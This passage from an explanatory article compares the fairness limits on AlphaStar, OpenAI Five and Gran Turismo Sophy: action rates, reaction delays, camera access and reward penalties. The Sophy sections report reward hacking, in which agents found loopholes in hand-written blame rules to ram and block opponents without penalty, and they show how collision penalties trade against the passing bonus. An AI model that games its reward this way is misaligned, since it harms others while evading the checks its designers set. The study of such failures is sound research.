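A fairer test would compare the agent and the humans only while they were fighting. The professionals Korzekwa studied usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, while the later Protoss agent still exceeded 500 EPM in its fastest moments. AlphaStar kept part of its old advantage if those moments came in battles, but it may have fought at about human speed if they came while it was giving routine orders at its base. The paper's figures cover whole games and do not separate combat from routine orders. However, DeepMind released the recordings of every Battle.net game, so other researchers can repeat Korzekwa's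 analysis on the later agent.

### Ratings on Battle.net

DeepMind tested AlphaStar in 360 games on Battle.net, using agents from three points in its training. For each race, the agent trained only to imitate humans played 30 games, the agent with 27 days of league training played 60, and the final agent, with 44 days, played 30. Battle.net chose the opponents, as it does for everyone, and the agents were not told who they were. The games took place on the four maps AlphaStar had trained on, out of the seven then in use. Human players can also narrow their selection to four.

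Blizzard rates players by Match Making Rating (MMR), which works much like Elo. The imitation agent averaged 3,699 MMR, above 84% of ranked players. The mid-training agent reached the top 0.5%, but its anonymity was compromised after 50 games, so DeepMind stopped the test while its rating was still rising. DeepMind spread the final agent's games over several accounts to make the agent harder to identify.

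| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Games won | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

All three ratings fall in the Grandmaster league. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so these percentages put the Protoss agent in roughly the top 65 and the Zerg agent in the top 220.

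Because the final agent's accounts did not start from scratch, DeepMind calculated these ratings itself, using Blizzard's statistical model. It checked the method on TLO's 200 most recent matches and got 6,334, compared with the 6,336 that Battle.net reported. TLO's rating was now slightly above that of the best later agent, although he had lost 5–0 to the December agents while playing a race that was not his usual one.

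DeepMind had estimated the December agents at just under 7,000 MMR, about 700 points above the later Protoss agent. Nobody can say how many of those points were due to the camera and the cap, because the training had also changed and the two ratings were measured differently. The earlier figure was an internal estimate for a single match-up on a single map, while the later one came from games against people playing all three races on four maps.

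Thirty games per race are enough to show that AlphaStar belonged near the top of the server, but too few to rank its match-ups. As Zerg, for instance, it played six games against other Zerg players and won five, and played ten against Terran players and won five.

AlphaStar also earned its ratings against people on Battle.net who did not know they were playing it, so they had no chance to prepare and usually no reason to look for a computer's weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how well the agent would perform against someone who played it repeatedly. This matters because MaNa had beaten the January camera agent by finding a manoeuvre that it kept answering in the same wrong way.

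### TLO's approval

The claim that AlphaStar played under professionally approved conditions rests mainly on a statement by TLO, printed in the paper. TLO wrote that the agent felt very different from the one in the first matches. He thought its control was excellent but that it "doesn't feel superhuman", or at least did nothing that a human could not do in theory. He found it better than people in some respects and worse in others. With its limited camera, it sometimes missed things when he did several things at once, so attacking in two places made sense again.

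TLO was well placed to judge, as a professional who had played both versions. But he was also a member of the AlphaStar team and a co-author of the paper, and he had helped design the limits he was approving, so his statement is not an independent review. The mistakes he described to Rock Paper Shotgun, such as AlphaStar hitting its own units with an ability that damages everything in an area, are easier to check because they should be visible in the published recordings.

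Two other professionals who advised the team commented in DeepMind's announcement. MaNa said that the caps and the camera made the games compelling, and that he could still spot some of the agent's weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer credited AlphaStar with the reflexes and speed of the best professionals. That is a high standard for a human limit, because most of the people AlphaStar met on Battle.net were not that good. An agent with that speed would have had a mechanical advantage over many of them even if it never exceeded human ability.

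## Which limits did OpenAI Five have, and which did it lack?

OpenAI limited how often its Dota 2 agent could act and how quickly it could react, but not how much of the map it could watch. Clicking speed was the main worry with AlphaStar because a StarCraft player commands dozens of units. A Dota 2 player mostly commands one hero, and Berner and colleagues consider reaction time the key measure of dexterity in that game.

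### The action rate

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game running at 30 frames a second, which limited each hero to 7.5 actions a second, or 450 a minute. In practice, the agent used about 150 to 170 a minute, according to OpenAI (2018).

This limit left almost no room for bursts, because OpenAI Five could not save up unused actions as AlphaStar could. The one exception was that the network could delay each action by up to three frames, so it could place one action at the end of a step and the next at the start of the following step, 33 milliseconds later. Berner and colleagues added this option for precise timing, but the agent did not learn to use it, and acting at the start of each step worked better.

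The limit did not make the agent aim more like a human. The network picked its target from a list of up to 189 units, or from a nine-by-nine grid of points around a unit. It never had to move a mouse to the target, so it could not misclick.

### The reaction delay

An event in the game can happen on any of the four frames in a step, so it waits 0, 1, 2 or 3 frames for the agent's next observation. The earliest the agent can respond is one frame after that. If the game also runs for k whole steps before carrying out the action, the delay in milliseconds is

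(w + 1 + 4k) × 33.3,

where w is the number of frames the event waited.

In June 2018, k was zero. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, calculated the average reaction time for The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). An average wait of 1.5 frames plus one frame to respond gives 2.5 frames, or about 83 milliseconds. OpenAI rounded this to 80 and acknowledged that it was faster than a human.

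OpenAI raised the delay to 200 milliseconds in July 2018, before an August public match it called the Benchmark. In its announcement, OpenAI described the new delay as much closer to human level. The Register (2018) said more bluntly that the change was meant to give the human players a chance.

The system Berner and colleagues describe acts with a delay of one observation (k = 1). While the network processes one observation, the game runs for four more frames and produces the next. The game then carries out the action the network chose from the first observation.

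| Version | Frames from event to action | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 1 to 4 | 33–133 ms | 83 ms |
| Final version | 5 to 8 | 167–267 ms | 217 ms |

The extra step was probably how OpenAI made the July change, since it brings the average close to the announced 200 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues give a different reason: the step saves computing power because the game and the network do not have to wait for each other. If both reasons are true, the size of the increase came from the length of a step, not from a measurement of how fast Dota players react.

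For comparison, Berner and colleagues cite a typical human reaction time of 250 milliseconds in controlled experiments, and say that this probably underestimates reaction times in a Dota game. A person in a simple reaction test only has to press a button at an expected signal, while a Dota player has to notice a spell, recognise it, choose a response and aim it. OpenAI Five needed no extra time for these steps, and its delay did not change with the state of the game.

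### No camera to move

OpenAI Five had no camera limit. It read the visible game state directly as numbers, through an interface that Dota 2's developer, Valve, provides for bots. Wang (2022) points out in *The Electric Brain*, a master's thesis comparing OpenAI Five with the later AlphaStar, that OpenAI Five therefore did not have to move a camera around the map, whereas AlphaStar did.

At every step, each hero's network received about 16,000 values. They included the position and health of every visible unit, how soon each hero could use each ability again, whether a hero was casting a spell, and when an incoming projectile would hit. When fog of war hid an enemy hero, the agent kept the data from the last sighting. The Register noted that the agent could also use these values to calculate the exact range of its attacks, which human players cannot do.

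OpenAI chose this design because it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because rendering every frame during training would have required many times more computation. Berner and colleagues did not think the difference significantly biased comparisons with humans. Brockman argued that map awareness is a basic skill, because players can scroll around, glance at the small overview map and jump between units with keys. A person can find the same information this way, but not all at once, and each check takes attention away from something else.

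The agent received no data on a few things that human players can see. Early versions, for example, lacked data on shrapnel zones, where projectiles rain down on enemies. The agent learned to walk out of these zones because its input data showed its health falling, but it did not learn to avoid entering them.

OpenAI Five may also have had some information that human players lack. On 18 August 2018, four days before the agent's first match at The International, Dota 2's annual world championship, OpenAI removed observations that it called "cheating" in its change log. OpenAI did not explain in the log what they were. The agent had presumably received them in all its earlier matches, including the Benchmark.

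OpenAI Five's delay of 217 milliseconds was a bigger advantage than it looks because the agent had no camera limit. It could respond within 267 milliseconds to any visible event, anywhere on the map. A person can react in 250 milliseconds only to something they are watching, and may not notice an attack elsewhere for several seconds.

### Five copies of one policy

OpenAI Five was five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. The copies had identical parameters but separate memories. Because teammates share vision, the copies received nearly identical observations, and each had an input identifying its hero.

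OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that the networks had no explicit communication channel, but they hardly needed one. Irpan (2018) pointed out that each copy could work out from the data what its teammates were doing. For example, if a teammate lost mana, the energy that spells use up, and one of its spells became temporarily unavailable, it had just cast that spell. Irpan had expected the task to need some communication, but found the cooperation less surprising once he considered how much each copy could see.

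The final network also linked the five copies. The link took the first quarter of each copy's processed observations and passed on the highest of the five figures for each value. OpenAI added it so that a copy could respond to the few inputs that only its teammates received. One of those inputs was a hero's own previous action, so a copy could in principle get information about what its teammates had just done. A human team has to share such information by voice chat or by watching one another.

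The copies also learned to put the team first. OpenAI used a setting called team spirit, τ, to control how far they shared rewards. A hero whose own reward was ρ received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄,

where ρ̄ is the average over the team. Suppose a hero makes a sacrifice that costs it 1 and gains a teammate 3. With τ = 0, the hero's reward is −1, so it learns to avoid the sacrifice. With τ = 1, every hero receives (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4, and the sacrifice pays. OpenAI raised τ to 1 over the course of training.

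### Restricted rules and scripted decisions

OpenAI Five's matches also had different rules from normal Dota 2. In June 2018, both teams had to use the same five heroes. Neither team could use invisibility, place wards (items that reveal part of the map) or fight Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward. OpenAI had lifted these restrictions by the Benchmark, where the teams chose from 18 heroes. The final version supported only 17, because a game update had changed one hero, Lich, too much.

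Most of these restrictions existed because OpenAI had not yet taught the agent those parts of the game. They applied to both teams but favoured the agent, which had trained on the restricted game while its opponents had learned the full one.

The courier rule shows how much a restriction could matter. A courier carries items from the shop to a hero. A normal team at the time shared one, which the enemy could kill, but at the Benchmark each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra couriers led to the agent's high-pressure style, because a constant supply of healing items let its heroes keep attacking when they would normally have to retreat. Many observers felt they were not watching real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single courier for The International, after training the agent that way for only about six days.

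The small hero pool also helped the agent in the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five's network could estimate its chance of winning from the first frames of a game. With 17 heroes, the number of possible match-ups is

C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 = 4,900,896,

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five heroes from n. OpenAI calculated the agent's chances for every match-up in advance and searched for the best choice at each turn. The full pool of 117 heroes would give about 22 quadrillion match-ups, far too many for this method.

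Hand-written scripts made some of the agent's decisions:

- which abilities to improve as a hero gained levels
- which items to buy
- which items to keep ready for use
- where to send the courier

Berner and colleagues believe the agent would eventually have played better without the scripts, so they were probably a handicap overall. But the scripts also spared the network from learning some difficult decisions. When OpenAI gave the network a new kind of action, it sometimes quickly learned never to use that action.

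### Results from August 2018 to April 2019

These are OpenAI Five's main matches from the Benchmark onwards.

| Date | Opponent | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Benchmark team | Won 2–1 | Draft in two games, audience chose the agent's heroes in the third; one courier per hero |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | Lost 1–2 | Draft; several couriers |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, at The International | Lost | Third party chose the heroes; one courier per team |
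| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players, at The International | Lost | Third party chose the heroes; one courier per team |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | Won 3–0 | Preset heroes in two games, draft in one |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | Won 4–0 | Preset heroes in one game, draft in one, same heroes for both teams in two |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance, in private | Won 3–0 | Draft |
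| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | Draft from 17 heroes |
| 18–21 April 2019 | Members of the public | Won 7,215 of 7,257 (99.4%) | Draft from 17 heroes |

The Benchmark team's players were in the top 0.05%, and four had played professionally. The draft seems to have strongly affected the result. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent's estimated chance of winning was 95% after the first draft and 76% after the second, and it won both games in under 25 minutes. In the third game, the audience deliberately gave it a poor combination of heroes, its estimated chance was 2.9%, and it lost.

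According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI Five lost both games at The International, after 52 and 46 minutes, but had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each. OpenAI did not think the change of courier caused the losses.

OpenAI (2019) attributed the later win over OG to eight times more training compute. The agent that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the one from The International, although it had the advantage of training on the version of Dota 2 used for the comparison.

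Two games are too few to show that OG could not have adapted. OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said afterwards that the team would win at least one game in five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. Irpan (2019), who quotes this interview, also notes that OG was by then only about 11th in one ranking of professional teams. He didn't think this mattered much, because OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams too.

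The public games are a better test of whether people could find weaknesses. The agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games (99.0%), excluding those that opponents abandoned. Its 42 losses came against 29 of the 3,193 teams that played it, so at least one team beat it more than once.

### Did reflexes decide the fights?

Critics of the 2018 matches complained that near-instant interruptions and perfectly timed joint attacks decided fights. In many Dota attacks, a hero appears suddenly and tries to finish a spell before the enemy can respond. One argument was about a hex, a spell that briefly turns a hero into a harmless creature. The pseudonymous writer Gwern links to a Reddit thread whose title defends a hex by OpenAI Five as "within the 200ms response time".

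The longer delay could have mattered only against very fast attacks. Suppose the agent has a spell that stops an attack instantly. If the attack gives 150 milliseconds' warning, the June 2018 version could always stop it, but the final version never could. If it gives 300 milliseconds, both versions could always stop it. A person who expected the attack might also stop it, but probably not in the middle of a large fight.

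Players at the Benchmark said OpenAI Five had an advantage in judgement and coordination as well as speed. In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*, the player Fogged said that human teams hesitate before a fight while they work out whether they are stronger, but the agent "would just instantly know" and attack. Another player, MoonMeander, recalled being about to kill an enemy hero when its courier arrived at the "frame-perfect moment". A script controlled the courier, so the network did not time that delivery.

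OpenAI replied that the agent's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes, and that it had seen no evidence that the agent played differently after its reaction delay was raised from 80 to 200 milliseconds. William "Blitz" Lee, a commentator and former professional who played against the agent, had also singled out its teamwork as "just overwhelming".

The match results support part of this reply. OpenAI's earlier one-on-one bot reacted even faster, in 67 milliseconds, and people still beat it with unusual tactics. OpenAI Five apparently had the same reaction delay when it lost at The International as when it beat OG eight months later, so the improvement must have come from something else. OpenAI Five also made strange decisions when it was losing. Live commentary on one of its games at The International, quoted by Gwern, describes it using an important spell with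 no enemies nearby. Fast reactions were not enough to win, but they may still have decided some fights.

OpenAI Five's teamwork depended on an inhuman interface, so the appeal to teamwork does not fully answer the complaint. Five copies of one policy read the same exact data on the same frame and could all attack in the same step. On a human team, one player has to call the attack, and the other four have to hear it and react. The commentary in Gwern's notes describes the combination as "human-comparable reaction time, but superhuman information processing".

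Irpan found OpenAI Five's reactions more believable by the match against OG, and compared them to those of a player with very good mechanics. He wasn't sure whether OpenAI had added more delay, but guessed that the agent still observed the game as often as before and waited a fixed time before acting. Berner and colleagues later described a similar system, but they do not report that the delay changed between the two events.

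OpenAI published no ablation of reaction delay and no tests comparable to those of AlphaStar's action cap and camera. It observed informally that play had not changed, but gave no figures. Berner and colleagues varied many other parts of the system, including the amount of training data per update, the reward and team spirit, but every training run they list used the same four-frame step.

OpenAI measured the effect of one restriction, the size of the hero pool. Early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. This probably understates how much a larger pool slows progress to professional level. After The International, OpenAI trained the agent with up to 25 heroes, but its play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match against OG.

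A similar test of the delay could have compared k = 0, 1 and 2 in the formula above, which give average delays of 83, 217 and 350 milliseconds. Games against people at each setting would have shown how much the agent's reflexes contributed to its wins.

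## How was Gran Turismo Sophy penalised for unsporting driving?

Sony AI used reward penalties to discourage Sophy from driving unfairly against other cars. DeepMind and OpenAI built most of their agents' limits into the interface, but that would not have worked here because the same turn of the wheel can be harmless on an empty track and a foul when another car is alongside. Sony AI's first attempts produced agents that were either too timid to race well or too rough for the stewards.

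### A flag for contact, but not for blame

Gran Turismo sent the agent a flag when its car touched another one, but the flag didn't show who had caused the contact or whether it deserved a penalty. Stewards decide both, and they also consider how the contact affects the cars in the next few moments. A small bump that has no effect on a straight can make a driver lose control in a corner, but the agent received the same flag for both.

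In Nature's *Peer Review File* for the 2022 paper, one referee suggested that racing etiquette simply meant that certain collisions were not allowed, and asked the researchers to cut their discussion of it. They replied that racing does not strictly forbid collisions, and acknowledged that they had no precise definition of "unsportsmanlike". Instead, they relied on rough measures and on the impressions of very good drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo.

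In a later experiment, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, 2025) asked ten people who knew the game to watch pairs of agents and choose the one that better met the goal of winning races while obeying the rules and maintaining good sportsmanship. They agreed with one another about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may have been about speed, since the goal included winning as well as sportsmanship.

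### The terms for driving and passing

Sophy observed the game and acted ten times a second. After each step it received a reward, which was a weighted sum of several terms that Wurman and colleagues calculated from the change since the previous step. Five terms concerned driving and passing. In the table, a prime (′) marks a value at the end of the step.

| Term | Amount per step | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
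| Course progress | ℓ′ − ℓ | ℓ: distance along the centre line, in metres |
| Off-course penalty | −(o′ − o) × v′² | o: total time off course; v: speed in km/h |
| Wall penalty | −(w′ − w) × v′² | w: total time touching a wall |
| Tyre-slip penalty | −Σ min(\|k′\|, 1) × \|θ′\|, over the four tyres | k: slip ratio; θ: slip angle |
| Passing bonus | Σ (d − d′), over nearby opponents | d: distance to an opponent, positive if it is ahead |

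Progress was the main reward, and the agent earned none while off course, which the game defines as having at least three tyres out of bounds. The off-course penalty grew with the square of the car's speed, because cutting a corner fast can gain a lot of ground.

The Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, needed different penalty settings. Cars there exceeded 300 km/h and could easily cut corners, so squaring the speed would have produced enormous penalties. The team used the unsquared speed and doubled the penalty in the first and last chicanes (tight sequences of bends). It also dropped the tyre-slip penalty on that track.

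The passing bonus was necessary because the agent did not learn to win from the progress reward alone. If the car in front was fast enough, the agent could follow it and collect plenty of reward without risking a crash. The bonus rewarded the agent for every metre it gained on an opponent between 40 metres ahead and 20 metres behind, and penalised it equally for every metre it lost. Without the penalty, the agent could have kept earning reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car. The penalty also encouraged the agent to defend its position.

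The passing formula depends only on how the distance between the cars changes. An agent gains as much by knocking an opponent backwards as by driving past cleanly, so any deterrent has to come from a separate penalty for collisions.

### Penalising every contact

Sony AI first penalised the agent for any collision, whoever caused it. According to Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the team tested agents trained this way against some of Polyphony Digital's best racers and found that the agents were too cautious. They sometimes braked unnecessarily or gave way when another car approached. A human opponent who noticed this could have forced them off the racing line.

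A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a pass is worth g in reward, a collision costs c, and the attempt leads to a collision with probability p. The attempt is worthwhile only if

g > p × c.

If g is 30 and c is 100, the agent should try the pass only when the risk is below 30%. The risk includes both the agent's mistakes and other drivers' mistakes, because the penalty applied to both. An agent that still drives clumsily in traffic will often do better by staying back.

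To demonstrate the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove alone. In the example above, raising c to 10,000 would reduce the acceptable risk to 0.3%, which is hard to achieve near drivers who might run into the agent. On empty track, the agent could still collect its progress reward with no risk.

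### Trying to penalise only the guilty driver

The team next tried to penalise the agent only for collisions it had caused. One idea was to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict which car was to blame, but Sony AI did not have enough labelled collisions. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, recalls in Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

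The researchers then wrote blame rules by hand, using the few examples they had and conversations with esports stewards. They tried several versions, but each time the agent found a way to hit opponents without being penalised. The stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

Sony AI does not describe the individual loopholes, but one could arise if, for example, the rule blamed whichever car was behind. An agent could then pull slightly ahead and turn into the other car without a penalty. The team could add an exception for that case, but the agent might find a similar collision that the exception did not cover.

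A blame rule can therefore match most of the stewards' decisions about human drivers and still fail as a reward, because those drivers were not looking for gaps in the rule. During training, the agent tries a great many manoeuvres and learns to repeat those that increase its reward, so a single type of unpenalised collision that gains a place may be enough to spoil its driving.

Just over a week before the July 2021 race, the latest agents were tested internally against Polyphony Digital's racers. They crashed into opponents to push them out of the way and blocked aggressively when opponents tried to pass. The feedback was that such agents would be thrown out of the event.

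### Three penalties for collisions

The team changed the reward, trained a new batch of agents and tested them in the week that remained. Training an agent to drive in traffic usually took 7 to 12 days, so there was little time for a second attempt.

The main change was to combine a small penalty for any collision with larger ones for clear faults. The any-collision penalty was

R_any = −max cᵢ,

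where cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in contact with opponent i and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means that touching two cars at once costs no more than touching one.

The rear-end penalty also depended on speed:

R_rear = −Σ cᵢ × aᵢ × ‖v − vᵢ‖².

Here aᵢ is 1 if opponent i is ahead of the agent and 0 otherwise, while v and vᵢ are the velocities of the two cars. Doubling the difference in velocity quadruples the penalty, so a gentle touch is penalised far less than a heavy shunt.

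The third penalty applied only at Sarthe:

R_unsporting = −max uᵢ.

The value of uᵢ is 1 in two situations: when the agent rear-ends or sideswipes opponent i on a straight, and when the two cars collide in a curve and the opponent did not run into the back of the agent.

These definitions lead to the following penalties for common incidents.

| Incident | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting (Sarthe only) |
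|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into the back of another car | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent sideswipes another car on a straight | Yes | Only if the other car is slightly ahead | Yes |
| Cars touch side by side in a curve | Yes | Only if the other car is slightly ahead | Yes |
| Another car runs into the back of the agent | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows why the team needed the any-collision penalty. An agent that brakes suddenly in front of another car, or swerves across to block it, may cause the other driver to hit it from behind. The two selective penalties do not cover this. The any-collision penalty applies to all contact, so the agent gains less from any gap in the other rules.

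The any-collision penalty was not enough on its own because it was the same for a light touch as for a dangerous shunt. A penalty large enough to deter the shunt would have brought back the timid driving. The rear-end penalty let the team punish one of the most common ways of making an opponent lose control without penalising every small contact more heavily.

These two penalties were not enough at Sarthe, where high speeds and difficult corners made it hard to train the agent to avoid collisions. Wurman and colleagues found that increasing the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty for contact that was more likely to be the agent's fault.

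The new penalties were still applied without a steward's judgement of who was to blame. If another driver turned into the agent in a curve at Sarthe, the agent was penalised for an unsporting collision. Wurman and colleagues describe the approach as conservative, and such mistakes at least push the agent towards caution.

The penalties did not cover blocking without contact, even though the testers had complained about aggressive blocking. The passing bonus encouraged the agent to defend. An agent that forced others to brake or leave the racing line would be penalised only if the cars touched.

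### The price of a contact

The effect of these penalties depends on their weights, which Sony AI tuned by hand for each track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) shows how such weights compare with one another in a later agent, which drives from camera images in Gran Turismo 7. The agent's reward builds on Sophy's, but several formulas differ. For instance, the speed-based penalty applies to every collision, not only those with a car ahead.

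A metre of progress earns 1 unit of reward, so the other weights can be read as distances. The figures below hold if speed in the formulas is in metres per second.

| Term | Weight | Value in metres of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.0 | +1 for each metre along the track |
| Overtaking | 3.0 | +3 for each metre gained on a nearby car |
| Any contact with a car | 6.0 | −6 for each step in contact |
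| Speed difference in a collision | 0.5 | −12.5 at 5 m/s; −50 at 10 m/s |
| Shortcut | 10.0 | −10 for each metre driven off course |
| Contact with a barrier | 20.0 | −20 for each metre driven against it |

The flat penalty for one step of contact between cars cancels the reward for 6 metres of progress. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so at 216 km/h the penalty equals what the car earns from progress during that step. Half a second of contact cancels the reward for 30 metres.

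The price is low compared with what a place can be worth. Suppose the agent hits a car 5 metres ahead at a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), and the other car spins and ends up more than 20 metres behind. The agent gains 25 metres on it within the range that counts, which earns

25 × 3 = 75.

If the contact lasts one step, the two collision penalties total 6 + 50 = 56, and the agent still has a net gain of 19.

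But the agent might do better by waiting for a clean pass, which would earn the full 75. Like most reinforcement learning agents, this one discounts later rewards, multiplying them by 0.9896 for every step of delay. A clean pass after t seconds is therefore worth about

75 × 0.9896^(10t)

now, if the bonus is treated as a single payment. After ten seconds that is 26, which is still more than the 19 from the shunt. The two options break even after about 13 seconds. On these figures, the agent has a reason to drive cleanly if it can expect a fair chance to pass soon, but not if it is stuck behind a car for much longer.

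The balance between reward and penalty depends a good deal on the weights. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), another study that used Gran Turismo 7, lists default weights of 1.0 for progress, 0.5 for the speed-based collision penalty and 0.5 for overtaking. With those weights, the same shunt would earn a reward of 12.5 and a penalty of 50. The researchers adjusted the collision and overtaking weights to make agents more aggressive or more timid, roughly as Sony AI had to do by trial and error in 2021.

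### Human checks after training

Sony AI relied on both the reward and selection among saved versions to produce a well-behaved agent. An agent's skills kept changing slightly even after its overall performance had stopped improving, so a later version might be better at one manoeuvre and worse at another. The team saved thousands of versions and had to choose which ones would race.

For the October 2021 rematch, the team first filtered candidate versions of the agent by measures such as lap times and collisions, then ran the remaining ones through a set of driving tests. A committee reviewed the results and videos and picked the versions that seemed most competitive and best behaved. These raced one another, and the finalists raced Polyphony Digital's test drivers, whose opinions counted towards the final choice. People's judgement of sportsmanship therefore influenced which agent raced,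 even though the team had been unable to write it into the reward.

The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerated from a standstill and soon reached the first chicane together. A group of Sophy agents might get through fairly smoothly, but with human drivers there was always some bumping. The researchers tried many versions of the reward before they found a starting policy that the test drivers accepted and that did not lose too many places. In October, Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The Sophy car that started in front still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

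### Why the agent became less timid

The final reward, like the first, penalised every collision, but the agent avoided other cars less than before. Sony AI attributes this to better driving in traffic and a better choice of training opponents. In the formula g > p × c, both changes reduce p, the risk of a collision. If the risk of a collision during a pass falls from 40% to 5%, a penalty of 100 lowers the expected reward by 5 instead of 40, so a pass worth 30 becomes attractive.

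The agent drove better in traffic partly because the team used larger neural networks, improved the learning algorithm and trained the agent in a wider range of racing situations. The team also gave it better information about the cars around it, and tried three ways of supplying this information.

The first worked like a simplified lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars. Up to about two dozen virtual rays from the agent's car measured the distance to the nearest opponent. The rays could miss a car that fell between them or was behind another car. They also did not show directly whether an opponent was speeding up or slowing down, which matters a great deal when following closely.

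The second approach divided the area around the agent into a grid. Each cell held details, including position and velocity, of only the nearest opponent in it. When a car moved slightly and crossed into another cell, the agent's predictions could change abruptly. More training might have smoothed this out, but the team worried that the problem would return against humans who drove differently from the training opponents.

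The version that raced used two lists, one for opponents up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and one for those up to 20 metres behind, with the position, velocity and acceleration of each car. The lists now included every car close enough to matter, and small movements rarely changed a car's place in its list.

Sony AI illustrates the result with a moment from the October race, when Sophy was side by side with an opponent on a straight. The agent's network predicts the future reward from each combination of steering and throttle. When the researchers moved Sophy's car closer to the opponent, the predicted reward was still highest for driving straight on and dropped sharply for steering into the other car. This is close to what a good racing driver does, although it is only one example.

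The July version was still timid around other cars, the researchers wrote in their published replies to Nature's referees. At one point on Sarthe, it slowed down and moved over to let a human driver pass. The week of redesign had apparently left the agent somewhat too cautious. Before October, the team adjusted the training scenarios to address this, along with the agent's poor starts and its difficulty catching cars 50 to 70 metres ahead.

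### A second attempt at judging fault

Sony AI later returned to judging fault. The version of Sophy that Ma and colleagues used as their baseline in 2025 had a complex rule for deciding who caused a collision. If Sophy was at fault under this rule, the penalty was the square of the difference in velocity. The reward also included a constant penalty for any contact, so an agent that found a loophole in the rule would still be penalised.

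Ma and colleagues also tested whether a language model could write the reward from a plain description of the goal. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models. GPT-4o included some way of discouraging collisions in all 200 reward functions they examined. They then checked how long the trained agents spent touching other cars or off the track, using the worst results from five Sophy agents as the limits.

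All ten final agents met these limits when a researcher watched the best agent after each round and gave the model written feedback. When a language model gave the feedback instead, only three of the ten did.

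## How much did clean driving cost Sophy?

The collision penalties made Sophy a much cleaner driver, and they seem to have hurt its performance little once it had learned to race in traffic. They probably hurt it more in July 2021, when Sophy gave way to human drivers it could have held off. Sony AI has not given a single figure for the effect, but its experiments and its two team races against people give a rough idea.

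### Removing the penalties

Wurman and colleagues trained agents for Sarthe with three versions of the reward. One kept every collision penalty, one dropped only the penalty that applied to any contact, and one dropped all the collision penalties. Each agent then drove four cars against four copies of the October 2021 Sophy in ten seven-lap races, and the researchers averaged the results.

The agents were compared on team score and on "questionable collisions", a rough count of contacts that might have earned a penalty. The eight cars score 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of finish, so two evenly matched teams of four would average 19.5 points each. A team's score can range from 10, for taking the bottom four places, to 29, for taking the top four.

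The agents became notably more aggressive as the researchers removed penalties, and stewards and test drivers judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike. One version lost only the any-contact penalty and was still penalized for rear-ending other cars and for collisions that were probably its fault. Penalties for clear faults were therefore not enough by themselves, which fits the team's earlier trouble with loopholes in its blame rules.

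It is less clear whether the rougher agents also won more. The researchers plotted the scores without listing the values, and described the agents only as more aggressive. The score axis runs from 10 to 25, so even the most successful agent presumably stayed well below 29. An average of 25 would be 5.5 points above a tie with Sophy, so dirty driving could have brought a moderate gain. Removing the penalties certainly led to more collisions. The collision axis goes up to 120, compared with 50 on a similar chart for the experiment on training opponents.

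Any extra points would also have been harder to keep in an official race, where stewards can make an offender slow to 100 km/h. If the penalty zone is on a straight where rivals are doing 300 km/h, each second of the penalty costs

(300 − 100) / 3.6 ≈ 56 metres.

A few seconds of that would wipe out most of what a driver could gain with a shove.

The team also tested Sophy without the passing bonus, the part of the reward that encouraged it to compete for places. The average team score fell from 19.73 to 14.88 against a slightly weaker version of Sophy. That loss of nearly five points a race is about as much as the roughest driving could plausibly have gained.

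The penalty for leaving the track made Sophy faster. When the researchers removed it, Sophy's average best lap on the Maggiore circuit slowed from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, and the share of laps that stayed within the track limits fell from 98% to 90%. Sophy drove alone in this test, so the test did not measure contact with other cars, but it shows that a rule against cheating does not have to slow an agent down.

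### The choice of training opponents

Sophy's conduct also depended on the opponents it trained against. Sony AI trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups, then raced them against the October Sophy at Sarthe.

| Training opponents | Team score | Questionable collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo's built-in AI and well-behaved earlier agents | Best of the three | Fewest |
| Built-in AI only | Middling | Many |
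| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Poor | More than the mixed group |

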